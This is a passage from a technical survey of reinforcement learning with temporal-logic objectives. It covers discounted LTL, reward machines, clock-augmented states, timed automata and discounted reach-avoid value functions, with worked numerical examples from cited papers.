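m > log(1 − v/λ1ⁿ) / log λ2.

With the factors 0.999 and 0.9982, a rod that arrives at step 100 must stay for about 615 steps, one that arrives at step 400 must stay for about 1,300, and one that arrives at the deadline must stay for about 3,800. All of them would comply after staying for 501 steps.

Almagor and colleagues use similar bounds to check a known system. With exponential weights, an event more than log v / log λ steps away cannot raise the value of "eventually p" above v. An automaton that tests whether a formula's value exceeds v therefore only needs to distinguish finitely many cases. They prove this check is in the same complexity class as ordinary LTL checking, although the automaton grows as λ approaches 1. Adding an operator that averages two values makes some of the questions undecidable.

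### Learnability

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that ordinary LTL permits PAC learning only for bounded formulas. Alur and colleagues proved that discounted LTL permits it for every formula if all discount factors are below 1, because the distant future then has little effect on a formula's value. If two trajectories agree for the first T steps, their values differ by at most λ_max^T, where λ_max is the largest discount factor in the formula. For λ_max = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, 459 steps are enough.

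The proof cuts the task off at step T and adds the history of basic facts to the state. The learner receives the formula's value as a single reward at the end, so existing PAC algorithms for fixed-length tasks apply. This shows that learning is possible but doesn't make it practical. Even with "inside" as the only basic fact, there are 2^459 possible histories, or about 10^138. Alur and colleagues' definition of PAC learning requires a bound on the number of samples, but the bound may be extremely large.

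Yang and colleagues (2023) generalise the argument. An objective is PAC-learnable if, for any tolerance, some finite number of steps determines its value to within that tolerance. They show that geometric LTL has this property, because once all operators have expired in the same step, later steps cannot affect the value. The resulting bound is loose. Two operators that each expire with probability 0.01 do so together about once in 10,000 steps, so the bound requires about 46,000 steps for a tolerance of 0.01.

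Yang and colleagues also apply the theorem to Bozkurt and colleagues' reward with two discount factors, as long as both factors are fixed below 1. Learnability is therefore no reason to prefer discounted logic to that reward. However, Bozkurt and colleagues use the discounted value to approximate a probability, whereas in discounted LTL it is the objective.

### Memory and reward machines

An exactly optimal policy for discounted LTL may need unlimited memory. The counterexample of Alur and colleagues can be pictured as a machine that takes a random number of steps, k0, to warm up. It then works for k1 steps, which the policy chooses, and shuts down for good. The formula asks for a long working period that begins early, with factors λ1 and λ2, and for an early shutdown, with factor λ2, where λ1 < λ2. The value is the smaller of

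λ1^k0 (1 − λ2^k1) and λ2^(k0+k1).

Working longer raises the left-hand value and lowers the right-hand one, so the best k1 is close to where they are equal:

λ2^k1 = 1 / (1 + (λ2/λ1)^k0).

For λ1 = 0.98 and λ2 = 0.99, the machine should work for about 69 steps if the warm-up took one step, 132 if it took 100 and 506 if it took 500. An optimal policy must therefore remember how long the warm-up took, and no finite memory can store every possible duration. Finite-memory policies can get arbitrarily close to the optimum, but Alur and colleagues leave open how to compute an optimal policy when the discount factors differ, even if the transition probabilities are known.

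If both factors are equal, the ratio λ2/λ1 is 1 and the best k1 no longer depends on k0. Alur and colleagues prove that this simplification extends to every formula with a single factor λ. For each such formula, they construct a reward machine whose discounted sum of rewards equals the formula's value on every trajectory. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can then maximise that sum, and an optimal policy needs only the machine's finite memory.

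The construction builds the machine from smaller machines for the formula's parts. For a basic fact, the machine gives a reward of 1 − λ at every step if the fact holds at the start, for a discounted total of 1, and otherwise gives no reward. "Not" replaces each reward c with 1 − λ − c, and "next" waits one step before starting the machine for the inner formula. For "or", the machine runs the machines for both parts in parallel and chooses its rewards so that its total always equals the larger of theirs. To do this, it stores the difference between the two totals so far, divided by λⁿ after n steps. Once this scaled difference reaches 1, the part with the smaller total can no longer overtake the other, so the machine drops it. "Eventually φ" works like a long "or" that starts a new copy of the machine for φ at every step and drops the copies whose totals have fallen too far behind.

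For "eventually always inside", the machine gives a reward of 1 − λ for each step of the first stay in the goal region. It rewards a later stay only once that stay's value exceeds that of the best one so far. The value of a trajectory with a single stay is therefore proportional to its discounted number of steps in the region. The bonus of De Lellis and colleagues ranks such trajectories the same way when there is no base reward or exit penalty.

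Alur and colleagues report no experiments with the construction. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025), which builds and tests monitors that give graded rewards, lists discounted LTL as future work.

### Robustness and compliance

The main argument for discounting the logic is that small errors in the estimated probabilities no longer change the result completely. Suppose an action keeps the system in a safe state but lets it slip out for good with probability q per step. The expected value of "always safe" is then

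(1 − λ) / (1 − λ + λq).

With λ = 0.99, this is 1 for q = 0 and 0.9999 for q = one in a million. Under ordinary LTL, the probability of staying safe forever is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, and telling the cases apart could take millions of samples. Under discounted LTL, either action is good enough. The engineer also chooses λ directly, whereas the guarantees for the surrogate rewards require a discount factor above a threshold that depends on the unknown system.

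But the same insensitivity can hide differences that matter. If q is one in 10,000, the value is still 0.99, although the system has only a 37% chance of staying safe for 10,000 steps. With λ = 0.9999, the value falls to about 0.50. So λ has to match how long the system will operate, and a value means little unless λ is stated with it.

The main objection is that the value is no longer the probability of compliance. Suppose the engineer needs the rod to enter by step 200 and stay for 200 steps. With both discount factors at 0.99, a policy that always enters at step 200 and stays for exactly 200 steps scores 0.116. A policy that always enters at step 100 and leaves after 50 steps scores 0.145, even though it never complies. In geometric LTL the value is a probability, but it is the probability of meeting randomly drawn time limits, not the engineer's.

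A threshold does not remove this objection when outcomes are random. With λ1 = 0.999 and λ2 = 0.9982, a policy that keeps the rod in the region from step 0 with probability 0.61, and otherwise never brings it there, has an expected value of 0.61. This is above the threshold of 0.606, but the policy fails 39% of the time.

One could instead maximise the probability that a trajectory's value exceeds v. *Categorizer Automata for Discounted-Sum Payoffs* (2026) studies a problem of this type, in which the payoff depends on which interval contains a discounted sum. Since a formula with a single factor reduces to such a sum, the approach could apply here when transition probabilities are known. The resulting probability would be a lower bound on the probability of compliance, because some compliant trajectories have values below v.

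## Putting the deadline in the state instead of the discount factor

In *Temporal Self-Imitation Learning*, Jia and Chen (2026) call tuning the discount factor "a blunt temporal preference". A small γ makes a late success almost worthless, and a large γ hardly rewards speed. For example, at γ = 0.999, finishing 100 steps sooner raises the return by only about 10%.

The alternative is to add a clock to the state. The policy can then choose its action according to how much time is left, and the reward can depend on whether the system met the deadline.

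### What a policy misses without a clock

Suppose a robot has to reach a loading bay within 40 steps. It reaches a junction at step 10 in half of all runs and is delayed until step 30 in the other half. From the junction, a short route takes 5 steps but leaves the robot stuck one time in five. A long route takes 20 steps and never leaves it stuck.

A policy with a clock takes the long route at step 10 and the short one at step 30, so it succeeds in 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90% of runs. Without a clock, the policy has to treat both arrivals at the junction alike. The long route then meets the deadline in 50% of runs and the short route in 80%, and choosing between them at random gives a success rate between those two.

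No choice of γ closes this gap. If the only reward is 1 on arrival, the learner takes the short route when 0.8γ⁵ > γ²⁰, which holds for γ below about 0.985. It then meets the deadline in 80% of runs, compared with 50% at a higher γ. Stopping every episode at step 40 makes the learner take the short route, because the long one then gives no reward in half of the runs, but the success rate still cannot exceed 80%.

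The clock matters here because the hold-up is random. In a deterministic system, a policy that always takes the quickest route to the goal region needs only the physical state to meet every arrival deadline that any policy can meet. The five pendulum policies of De Lellis and colleagues had no clock and still swung the rod up in time.

A policy may need a clock to meet a requirement to stay somewhere, even when nothing is random. Suppose a drone has to reach its hovering position by step 500 and must not leave it before step 1001, but its battery lasts for only 600 steps of hovering. The climb takes 100 steps. If the drone takes off at once, it has to leave at step 701, which is too early. It has to take off between steps 300 and 400. A parked drone is in the same state at step 0 as at step 300, so a policy without a clock can't time the take-off.

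### How many states the clock adds

For the fixed-stay formula, which requires a stay of d further steps to begin by step T, the augmented state is (x, t, e, m), where x is the physical state, t is the number of steps elapsed, e is a flag that equals 1 during a stay, and m is the length of that stay so far. At each step, t increases by 1. If the new physical state is inside the goal region and no stay is under way, e becomes 1 and m starts at 0. If a stay is already under way, m increases by 1. If the new physical state is outside the region, e and m return to 0. The run passes when m reaches d. It fails if the system is outside the region at step T or later without having passed.

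With T = d = 500, a system that is outside and can still succeed has 500 possible clock values. A system that is inside has 501 possible starting steps for its stay and 500 possible lengths, or 250,500 combinations. From step 500 onwards, the clock no longer matters, because any exit is final and only the length of the stay counts. Merging the combinations that differ only in the clock leaves about 126,000.

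The definition of De Lellis and colleagues takes much less memory, because its monitor tracks only a label and the clock, which have about 1,500 combinations for the pendulum. Their Q-table would grow from about 40,000 entries to at most 60 million. The actual number would be lower, since a state outside the region can't have the label "holding".

A larger table does not require proportionally more experience. The clock changes by a known rule and doesn't affect the physics, so one observed movement of the rod can update the entries for every clock value. A neural network can take the clock as one more input and doesn't need a separate entry for each value.

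### A reward at a fixed step

Let H be the step by which the outcome is always settled. For the definition this is k_p, provided k_s ≤ k_p, and for the fixed-stay formula it is T + d. Pay a reward of 1 on the transition after step H if the run has met the requirement, and pay nothing otherwise. Every successful run then has the return γ^H and every other run has the return 0, so

expected return = γ^H × probability of compliance.

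The factor γ^H is the same for all policies, so discounting with any γ above 0 ranks them by their probability of compliance, provided the policy receives the clock and the flags as input. Balakrishnan and colleagues proved the undiscounted version, where the reward comes on first acceptance. Giving the reward at a fixed time extends the result to discounted learners and removes the preference for early success that discounting otherwise creates in the fixed-stay formula.

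If the monitor confirms success at step t, the learner can receive a reward of γ^(H−t) immediately instead of waiting until step H. This reward contributes γ^t × γ^(H−t) = γ^H to the return. For example, with γ = 0.99 and H = 1000, the learner receives 0.018 if the rod completes its stay at step 600 and 1 if it does so at step 1000.

One can even set γ to 1. All returns lie between 0 and 1, and no augmented state recurs because the clock only moves forwards. If the transition probabilities are known, one pass through the Bellman equation from step H back to step 0 gives the exact values. Repeated updates no longer need discounting to converge.

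If γ stays below 1, the signal can be tiny. For the pendulum's 1000 steps and γ = 0.99, policies that comply 95% and 96% of the time differ in expected return by only 4 × 10⁻⁷. At γ = 0.9, γ^H rounds to zero in single precision. Multiplying the reward by γ^−H restores the scale at the start of the run, but a network then has to represent a wide range of values. When γ is 0.99, the value of a nearly certain success grows from 1 at step 0 to about 23,000 at the end.

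Rescaling does nothing about sparsity. If an untrained policy complies in one run out of a million, the learner needs a million episodes on average before it sees any reward. The progress term of Balakrishnan and colleagues, which addresses this, is an example of potential-based shaping. One chooses a function Φ of the augmented state, such as a measure of progress, and adds

γ Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

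to the reward at every step. In the discounted sum, each intermediate Φ appears once with a plus and once with a minus and cancels. Only the terms for the first and the last state remain. If Φ is 0 at the end of every run, whether it succeeded or failed, the shaping adds the same constant to every policy's return and leaves the ranking alone. With a clock in the state this is easy to arrange, because Φ can depend on t. In their version, Φ combines the distance to the next required region with the distances between the regions that follow.

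### Timed automata in learning

Wang and colleagues follow this plan closely. A timed automaton monitors the formula. A visit within the time window earns a reward of 100, and an early, late or missed visit sends the automaton to a sink state where no further reward is possible. In their formal definition, the combined model's state contains only the grid cell and the automaton's state, although the transitions depend on the time. A later passage adds the clock's value, which the learner needs if it has to wait before entering a cell.

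On the 10 × 10 grid, the robot had to visit one cell between steps 10 and 15 and another between steps 25 and 30. The policy network received the automaton's state and the history of observations, from which it could infer the time. The success rate was about 90%, but without a baseline it is hard to tell how much the timed automaton contributed.

In a smaller grid, Wang and colleagues also gave the robot a penalty of 5 for each move and found that it still met its time windows. They conclude that such penalties do not interfere with the temporal constraints. The penalties leave the constraints unchanged, but they can change which policy is best. With a reward of 100 for success, an extra move is worth its penalty only if it raises the probability of success by more than five percentage points.

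Roy and colleagues allow more general rewards with their timed reward machines. The policy chooses an action and a waiting time d before it, and the action takes one unit of time. A reward at time t is weighted by γ^t, however many decisions came before it, so the Q-learning update multiplies the value of the next decision by γ^(d+1). If γ applied once per decision, waiting ten units would discount later rewards no more than not waiting.

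The machine can also pay or charge at a constant rate c while the system waits. When time comes in whole units, a wait of length d contributes

c (1 − γ^d) / (1 − γ),

which is the usual sum. When delays are real numbers, the sum becomes an integral, and the contribution is

c (1 − γ^d) / (−ln γ).

With γ = 0.9, waiting two units at a cost of 2 per unit has a discounted cost of 3.80 in the first case and 3.61 in the second.

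With real-valued delays, a best policy may not exist. In one of Roy and colleagues' examples, the system must wait a positive amount of time before its first move, although waiting costs money. The return approaches 11.3 as the wait shrinks towards zero, but a wait of exactly zero breaks the rule and makes the reward for that move −10 instead of 5. If delays must be whole time units, the policy can wait 0 or 1, and either choice breaks one of the machine's timing rules and gives a negative return.

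The best delays therefore often lie just beside a whole number. Roy and colleagues use an abstraction in which the learner records only each clock's nearest whole value and which side of it the clock is on. They prove that Q-learning on this finite model comes within any chosen margin of the best return, but only for some discount factor sufficiently close to 1. The proof requires the return to be almost linear in the delays, which heavy discounting prevents. When time is measured in whole units, the discount factor doesn't have to be close to 1.

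In Roy and colleagues' experiments, the combined model for a taxi task with 500 environment states and a five-state machine has 127,500 states with whole-number clocks and 23.4 million with real-valued ones. Q-learning visited 910 and 2,990 of these states, respectively, and training took less than a minute and a half in both cases. The researchers attribute the small numbers to combinations that no policy can reach. Even if every combination were reachable, the limit of 300,000 training steps would have kept the learner from visiting more than a small part of the larger model.

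The learner also computes the reward the machine would have given if its clocks had shown slightly different values, or if the learner had waited for a different time. This raised average returns over ten runs in both the taxi task and a frozen-lake task. Timed machines also did better than ordinary reward machines, but part of the difference may come from the extra actions, since learners using ordinary machines could not choose to wait.

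In one experiment, a taxi had to pick up its passenger after at least 12 time units, reach a green zone within the next 15, and deliver the passenger within another 15. The learner did not reliably find a policy that met all three limits when it received a reward of 1 only for completing everything, but it did with intermediate rewards for each limit. This matters for the reward at a fixed step, because sparsity was already a problem in a task far shorter than the pendulum's 1000 steps. However, such intermediate rewards, unlike potential-based shaping, don't in general preserve the ranking of policies by probability of compliance.

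### Drawing the subgoal times in advance

If a robot must reach regions A and B, each at some time in the next 160 steps, it is unclear which one a progress reward should guide it toward. Meng, Chen and Fan (2025), in *TGPO*, resolve this by sampling a specific time for each region, for example step 35 for A and step 120 for B, which turns the task into a sequence of timed subgoals. The policy receives these times as inputs, together with the current time, the number of subgoals completed, a flag for reach-and-stay, and flags for constraints such as avoiding an obstacle. For the fixed-stay formula, one would sample an arrival step n of at most T and require a stay from n to n + d.

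At every step, the system receives more reward the closer it is to its current subgoal. It also receives a bonus for completing each subgoal, another for completing them all, and a penalty for breaking a constraint. At the end, it receives the robustness score of the whole formula. This score matters because the reach-and-stay flag checks the region only at the start and end of the required stay, so the flag records success even if the system leaves in between and comes back in time.

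During training, some dates are drawn uniformly at random, some are drawn with a bias toward dates that have a high value under the learned value function, and some come from the best earlier runs. Uniform draws alone gave a success rate of 80% on a simple point robot. Value-guided draws alone gave only 54%, probably because early value estimates are poor and confine the search to bad dates. The mixture gave 89%.

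Meng and colleagues tested the method on ten formulas in each of five simulated systems, with seven training runs per formula and horizons of 100 or 200 steps. On the point robot it succeeded in 87.5% of tests, compared with 84.1% for the best baseline, which adds a segment of past states to the input. The gap was far wider on harder systems. The method reached 86.5% on a quadrotor and 61.6% on a four-legged robot, where most baselines stayed below 10%. The baselines had an advantage in these tests, because each made ten attempts per starting state and kept the one with the highest robustness, while the new method made only one.

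A further experiment on the point robot separates the effect of the clock from that of the reward:

| Added to the physical state | Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Time and flags | Final robustness score only | 11.7% |
| Nothing | Score, constraint penalty and distance | 11.4% |
| Time | Score, constraint penalty and distance | 47.5% |
| Time and flags | Score, constraint penalty and distance | 84.6% |

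With the same reward, adding the clock to the state raises the success rate by 36 percentage points, and adding the flags raises it by another 37. When the learner gets only a single score at the end of the run, the clock and flags make almost no difference. Putting the deadline in the state makes the right policy possible, but the learner still needs guidance to find it.

When Meng and colleagues extended the horizon to as many as 1,000 steps on the point robot, with simpler formulas, their method's success rate stayed high while those of the other reinforcement-learning methods fell sharply. Their experiments used at most five dates per formula, and the method does not handle "or" or requirements that recur forever. It also fixes all dates at the start, which suits their deterministic test systems, but a robot that is randomly delayed might need to revise its schedule.

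### Targets instead of deadlines

Jia and Chen also show the policy a clock, but the time limit that goes with it comes from the learner's own successes. For each starting configuration, the method stores the fastest successful completion time so far, D. The policy sees the elapsed time and D. A success at time T then earns

r × [1 + min(D/T, 1)],

where r is a fixed success reward. A run that misses the target can continue and still earn more than r, so D is not a deadline. In addition, the learner keeps the five fastest successful runs for each configuration and imitates them, giving more weight to faster ones.

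They tested the method on 15 tasks with a simulated robot arm and 15 grid-world tasks. The six baselines included PPO, a standard algorithm for training policy networks, on its own, with a penalty per step, and with imitation of high-return runs. The new method had the best overall success rates and completion times on both sets of tasks. A clock with a fixed target equal to the episode limit was enough to improve training success over plain PPO. On the robot-arm tasks, the full method succeeded 95.1% of the time and used 33.4% of the permitted time on average, counting each failure as 100%. Without the extra weight for faster runs, the figures were 89.3% and 38.6%. The standard deviations of the success rates, across tasks and training runs, are about five percentage points, nearly as large as the difference between the two success rates.

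This reward can rank policies wrongly when the task has an actual deadline. With r = 1, a target of 200 steps, a deadline of 400 steps, and no discounting or other rewards, a policy that always finishes at step 400 earns 1.5. A policy that finishes at step 200 with probability 0.8 and otherwise fails earns 1.6 on average, although it misses the deadline in a fifth of its runs. However, the bonus at most doubles the reward, so a policy that succeeds half the time or less can never rank above one that always succeeds.

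### When the timer can go

So and colleagues use their countdown timer even for requirements that have no deadline. For these, they find the smallest starting value at which the best achievable robustness equals the best achievable without a time limit. A policy that starts with this value has no spare time, so it must finish as early as it can.

They prove that the policy can do without the timer when an "until" requirement has no deadline and its final condition concerns only the current state. In each state, the policy looks up the smallest sufficient timer value afresh and takes the best action for that value. Each action either brings the end one step closer or leads to a state with a better achievable score. The proof assumes that only finitely many scores are possible, so the score cannot keep improving forever and the system eventually finishes. In their two-state example, the smallest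 sufficient value in state 0 is 1, and the only action that succeeds within one step is the move to state 1.

If another task follows, the policy must also remember whether it has completed the first, which takes one bit. The result relies on deterministic dynamics. With random delays, as at the robot's junction, the right action depends on the time left before a real deadline, so the state still has to include the timer.

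A deadline also makes it easier to supervise a policy that someone else designed. The filter that So and colleagues describe replaces an action only when it would make the specification impossible to satisfy. Without a deadline, this filter can't guarantee that the system reaches its goal, because the system can delay forever. If every "until" has a time limit, the filter guarantees that the system satisfies the specification, provided that this was possible at the start.

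They demonstrated this on a two-agent grid with a 60-step limit for reaching a worksite, and on a small drone with a 50-step limit. In the drone test, only the filter for the full specification produced a satisfactory flight, while the unfiltered policy and the one filtered only for safety crashed or got trapped. These are single demonstrations without success rates. The guarantee also assumes a deterministic system, and it would mean much less where every action leaves success possible but uncertain.

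## Value functions whose sign says whether the goal is reached

A discounted return lets reward at one step make up for a shortfall at another, so a trajectory in which a rod drops out of the goal region for one step can still have a high return. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, see this as a basic mismatch, because whether a system reaches or avoids a set does not depend on how much reward it accumulates. They start from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory in which the value of a trajectory is its best or worst margin. These are the robustness scores of "eventually" and "always". They propose learning the best achievable margin from every state instead of the best expected return.

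### Best and worst margins

Let h(x) be a goal margin, positive exactly when x lies in the goal region. For the pendulum it is again 0.42 minus the distance from upright rest. Let c(x) be a safety margin, positive exactly when x is allowed, such as the distance to an obstacle. Suppose that the action u determines the next state f(x, u). There are three value functions:

- The reach value is the largest h(x_t) that any policy can attain at any step t.
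- The avoid value is the smallest c(x_t) along the whole trajectory, under the policy that keeps this minimum as high as possible.
- For the reach-avoid value, each possible arrival step t scores the smaller of h(x_t) and the lowest safety margin up to t. The value is the best score over all t and all policies.

A positive reach-avoid value means that the system can enter the goal region without a violation on the way.

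Separating the first step from the rest gives a Bellman equation for each. The best margin from x is either the margin at x itself or the best margin from the next state, so

V_reach(x) = max{ h(x), max_u V_reach(f(x, u)) }.

For avoiding, the worst margin is the smaller of the present one and the worst one still to come:

V_avoid(x) = min{ c(x), max_u V_avoid(f(x, u)) }.

For reach-avoid, the system can count the present state as its arrival or carry on, and c(x) limits the score in both cases:

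V_RA(x) = min{ c(x), max{ h(x), max_u V_RA(f(x, u)) } }.

*Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2024) adds a disturbance that an imaginary opponent chooses after seeing the action, so "max over u" becomes "max over u, min over the disturbance". A positive value then means success against every disturbance within the assumed bounds.

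Maximising the margin can be wasteful, since any positive margin meets the requirement. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) presents a method for finding the lowest-cost policy among those that succeed. The method adds to the state a flag that records any violation and a budget that shrinks by the cost of each action. An arrival counts only if the flag is clear and the budget is not negative. In simulation this cut the total cost by up to 57%, with goal-reaching rates comparable to those of other methods. If every step costs 1, the budget counts down to a deadline. During training the policy is stochastic, and the Bellman equation averages over its actions. As with average robustness, the sign of such an average does not show whether every run succeeds. The method later switches to a deterministic version of the policy and adjusts the values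 to it.

### Why the equations have false solutions

The contraction argument for ordinary returns relied on the factor γ in front of the next state's value, and the equations above have no such factor. If two guesses differ by 1 everywhere and both are larger than every margin, the reach update leaves them 1 apart.

These equations can also have more than one solution. No pendulum margin exceeds 0.42, so the constant function V = 1 solves the reach equation in every state, even for a rod whose motor is broken. Each state gets its value from the next state, without the goal ever having to be reached. Xuan and colleagues' rejecting state had the same problem, since its value could be any number.

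A common remedy mixes the present margin into the update. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, still use it. With signs reversed to match the convention here, their equation without disturbances is

V(x) = (1 − γ) c(x) + γ min{ c(x), max_u V(f(x, u)) }.

This is a contraction with a unique solution, which tends to the avoid value as γ tends to 1. At any fixed γ, however, the sign can be wrong. Suppose a car has a safety margin of 1 until a crash that it cannot avoid, and a margin of −0.1 from then on. Its value n steps before the crash is 1 − 1.1 γⁿ. This is positive, wrongly indicating safety, when the crash is at least 2 steps away at γ = 0.95, 10 steps at γ = 0.99, or 96 steps at γ = 0.999. Jiang and colleagues turn the learned value into a safety cost that is zero in every state with a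 safe sign, so the driving policy would incur no safety cost for such a crash until the car was closer to it.

The same mixture in the reach equation causes the opposite error, so distant goals are classed as unreachable. Li and colleagues say that earlier methods therefore solved a series of such equations while raising γ towards 1. They show that on a simulated highway the older method's reach-avoid set is too small if γ stays at 0.95.

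### Discounting the margins themselves

Li and colleagues put the discount factor into the definition instead. They multiply every margin at step t by γ^t, so an arrival at step t scores the smaller of γ^t h(x_t) and the lowest γ^τ c(x_τ) for τ up to t. Everything after the first step then has a common factor of γ, which gives

V_γ(x) = min{ c(x), max{ h(x), γ max_u V_γ(f(x, u)) } }.

The update is a contraction because only its last term depends on the guess, and that term is multiplied by γ. Multiplying by γ^t cannot change a sign, so for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, V_γ is positive exactly where safe arrival is possible, and there is no need to raise γ during training.

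Discounting can still favor an earlier success with a smaller margin. With γ = 0.95, a margin of 0.1 at step 10 has a discounted value of 0.060, while a margin of 0.4 at step 50 has a value of 0.031. But as long as nothing is random, every success has a higher value than every failure, however late the success comes.

Discounting can hide how close a failed trajectory came to the goal. Suppose a rod swings up to just outside the goal region and falls back. Without discounting, its value is the margin at its closest approach, so a learner can tell that it nearly succeeded. With discounting, its negative margins shrink towards zero over time, so their supremum is 0. Every trajectory that stays safe but never reaches the goal therefore has a value of exactly 0, however close it came.

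This also weakens the case against additive returns. Suppose h is 1 inside the goal region and −1 outside, and the safety margin is large enough that it never limits the score of a safe arrival. Then V_γ is γ^T if the system first arrives safely at step T, and is never positive if it doesn't arrive safely. An ordinary learner that receives a reward of 1 on safe arrival, and nothing if it violates the constraint first, has a return of γ^T or 0. In a deterministic system, both values are therefore positive exactly when the system can reach the goal safely. Graded margins add information about how safely the system travels and how far inside the region it gets, and they can make the value function smoother.

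Li and colleagues illustrate the smoothness with a one-dimensional system,

x_(t+1) = 1.01 x_t + 0.01 (u_t + d_t),

with control u between −1 and 1 and disturbance d between −0.5 and 0.5. The state has to get below −1 without falling to −2. If both sides push as hard as they can, the distance from 0.5 grows by 1% a step, so every start between −2 and 0.5 succeeds and no start from 0.5 upwards does. At 0.5 the undiscounted value drops abruptly from about 0.5 to −1.5, which is hard for a neural network to fit. V_γ has no such jump, because a start close to 0.5 arrives very late and its value fades to zero. From 0.49 the system needs 504 steps, and at γ = 0.95 its value is below 10⁻¹².

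### How late an arrival can be

A positive value of 10⁻¹² is useless if the estimate has an error of 0.01. An arrival with margin m stands out from an error of size ε only if γ^t m > ε, that is, if

t < log(m/ε) / log(1/γ).

| γ | Margin 1, error 0.01 | Margin 0.42, error 0.01 | Margin 1, error 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 43 steps | 35 steps | 65 steps |
| 0.95 | 89 steps | 72 steps | 134 steps |
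| 0.99 | 458 steps | 371 steps | 687 steps |
| 0.999 | 4,602 steps | 3,735 steps | 6,904 steps |

The middle column uses the largest margin the pendulum can have. γ must exceed about 0.9926 for an arrival at the pendulum's deadline of 500 steps to be distinguishable from estimation error. Reducing that error tenfold at γ = 0.95 extends the latest detectable arrival by only 45 steps.

Raising γ can also remove a guarantee that V_γ is smooth. Li and colleagues prove that V_γ changes no faster than the margins do if γL is below 1, where L is the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. Near the upright position, a small tilt of the pendulum can grow by about 21% in one step, so the guarantee requires γ below about 0.82. At that value, an arrival's contribution to V_γ falls below an error of 0.01 after 19 steps, or about one second. The condition is sufficient,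 not necessary, but any γ that meets it is far too small for the 500-step deadline.

In their own tests, Li and colleagues used shorter tasks, a race between two small drones and a simulated overtaking manoeuvre on a highway. They set γ = 0.95 and checked arrivals over 15 and 30 steps. Smaller values of γ shrank the learned set of successful starts, while larger ones destabilised training. Even at 0.95, a positive learned value did not guarantee success. From starts with a positive value, the policy succeeded in 89% of drone simulations and 99% of highway simulations. Li and colleagues therefore add a separate check, which simulates the policy and bounds how far disturbances could push the system off course. All simulated runs from starts that passed the less conservative of the check's two versions succeeded. So did 50 flights with real drones, excluding a few crashes that Li and colleagues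 blamed on batteries and position sensors.

### From a value to an arrival time

A larger value also bounds the arrival time. Let h_max be the largest possible goal margin. If V_γ(x) is above a positive number v, some policy reaches a positive margin at a step t with γ^t h_max > v. Choosing

v = h_max γ^(k_s + 1)

therefore guarantees arrival by the settling time k_s. For the pendulum at γ = 0.99, v is about 0.0027. The test is conservative because a deep entry and an early entry can have the same value. A rod whose margin never exceeds 0.3 has to reach that margin by step 467 to pass, and one that never exceeds 0.1 by step 358.

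*A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (Tabbara, Badr and Sibai, 2025) makes such bounds rigorous when the dynamics are known. It divides the state space into cells and computes a lower and an upper bound on V_γ for each cell, allowing for every state the system could be in after a step. If a cell's lower bound v is positive, a system starting there reaches the goal within log(v/h_max)/log γ steps, and its safety margin at each step τ before that is at least v/γ^τ. For example, with γ = 0.96, h_max = 0.5 and v = 0.1, the system reaches the goal within 39 steps, and if it has not reached it by step 20, its safety margin at that step is at least 0.226.

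They tested this on a Dubins car, a model of a vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The car had to reach a disc while avoiding a round obstacle, with time steps of 0.3 seconds. Of 1.73 million cells, 983,988 had a positive lower bound. One simulated run from each of these cells reached the disc in time and kept the guaranteed safety margin. For the 458,296 cells with a negative upper bound, they tried every possible sequence of actions from nine starting points per cell, and every sequence failed within the predicted time.

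In this test, values of γ between 0.8 and 1 gave similar maps, as long as the computation ran until successive updates differed by at most 10⁻⁸. Late arrivals are therefore lost mostly because of estimation error, which is far larger in a neural network. Tabbara and colleagues prove, under the same smoothness condition and a few others, that the error from the grid is at most proportional to the cell size divided by 1 − γ. Keeping the same guarantee when γ rises from 0.95 to 0.99 thus requires cells a fifth as wide, or 125 times as many cells in three dimensions.

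### Why staying is different

Reaching a goal happens at a definite step, so its discounted value stays positive, but staying safe forever has no such step. If the safety margin is always positive and bounded, γ^t c(x_t) tends to zero, and the worst discounted margin over the whole future is exactly 0. At γ = 0.95, a car that always keeps a metre from the wall has the value 0, and so does one that always keeps a millimetre. A car that stays clear for 100 steps and then hits the wall with a margin of −0.1 has the value −0.0006. The sign of the exact value still separates the safe cars (zero) from the one that crashes (negative), but the sign of an estimate with any error cannot reliably do so.

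No lower bound on the discounted avoid value can therefore be positive, so such a bound cannot certify any state as safe. Tabbara and colleagues (November 2025) therefore set γ = 1 for avoidance, and they deal with the false solutions by starting the updates from the margins themselves. After k updates the value is the worst margin over the next k steps, and further updates can only lower it. On a finite grid it can take only finitely many values, so the updates eventually stop changing it. Stopping before then could certify an unsafe state, because failures beyond step k would not yet count. The discounted reach-avoid calculation can be stopped at any time because its lower bound rises from below. On the car's grid, the avoid calculation took 89 updates and certified 973,616 cells, and one run of 1,000 steps from each certified cell produced no violation.

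In July 2026, El-Hajj and colleagues presented an operator for continuous time that preserves reachability under discounting. They weight the margin at time s by e^(−λs), where λ is a discount rate per unit of time, and each update looks ahead over an interval of length σ. It takes the best discounted margin within the interval or, if that is better, the discounted value at its end. The update is a contraction with factor e^(−λσ), and they prove that its only solution also solves the corresponding Hamilton–Jacobi equation. The proof assumes that:

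- the dynamics do not change over time, and respond continuously to the control and without unbounded sensitivity to the state;
- the set of controls is closed and bounded;
- the goal margin is bounded, does not change over time, has limited slope and has the correct sign everywhere.

They report close agreement with conventional numerical solutions, including at the boundary where the sign changes. They also write that earlier work achieved either contraction or the correct meaning, but not both. But Li and colleagues' discrete-time equation already had both, so the advance is the continuous-time result.

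El-Hajj and colleagues count negative values as success. Over an infinite horizon, only their strict definition of the reachable set, V < 0, is correct. At one point they define it by V ≤ 0, which every state satisfies because discounting shrinks bounded margins to zero. For the avoid case, which they call "entirely analogous", the control maximises instead of minimising, and this again gives every safe state the value 0 over an infinite horizon. Their operator therefore preserves the sign for reaching but does not solve the difficulty with staying.

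### Reaching and then staying

The reach-avoid value counts a rod that swings through the goal region and falls out again as a success. A requirement to arrive and stay needs two calculations in sequence. For the fixed-stay formula, start with S_0(x) = h(x) and compute

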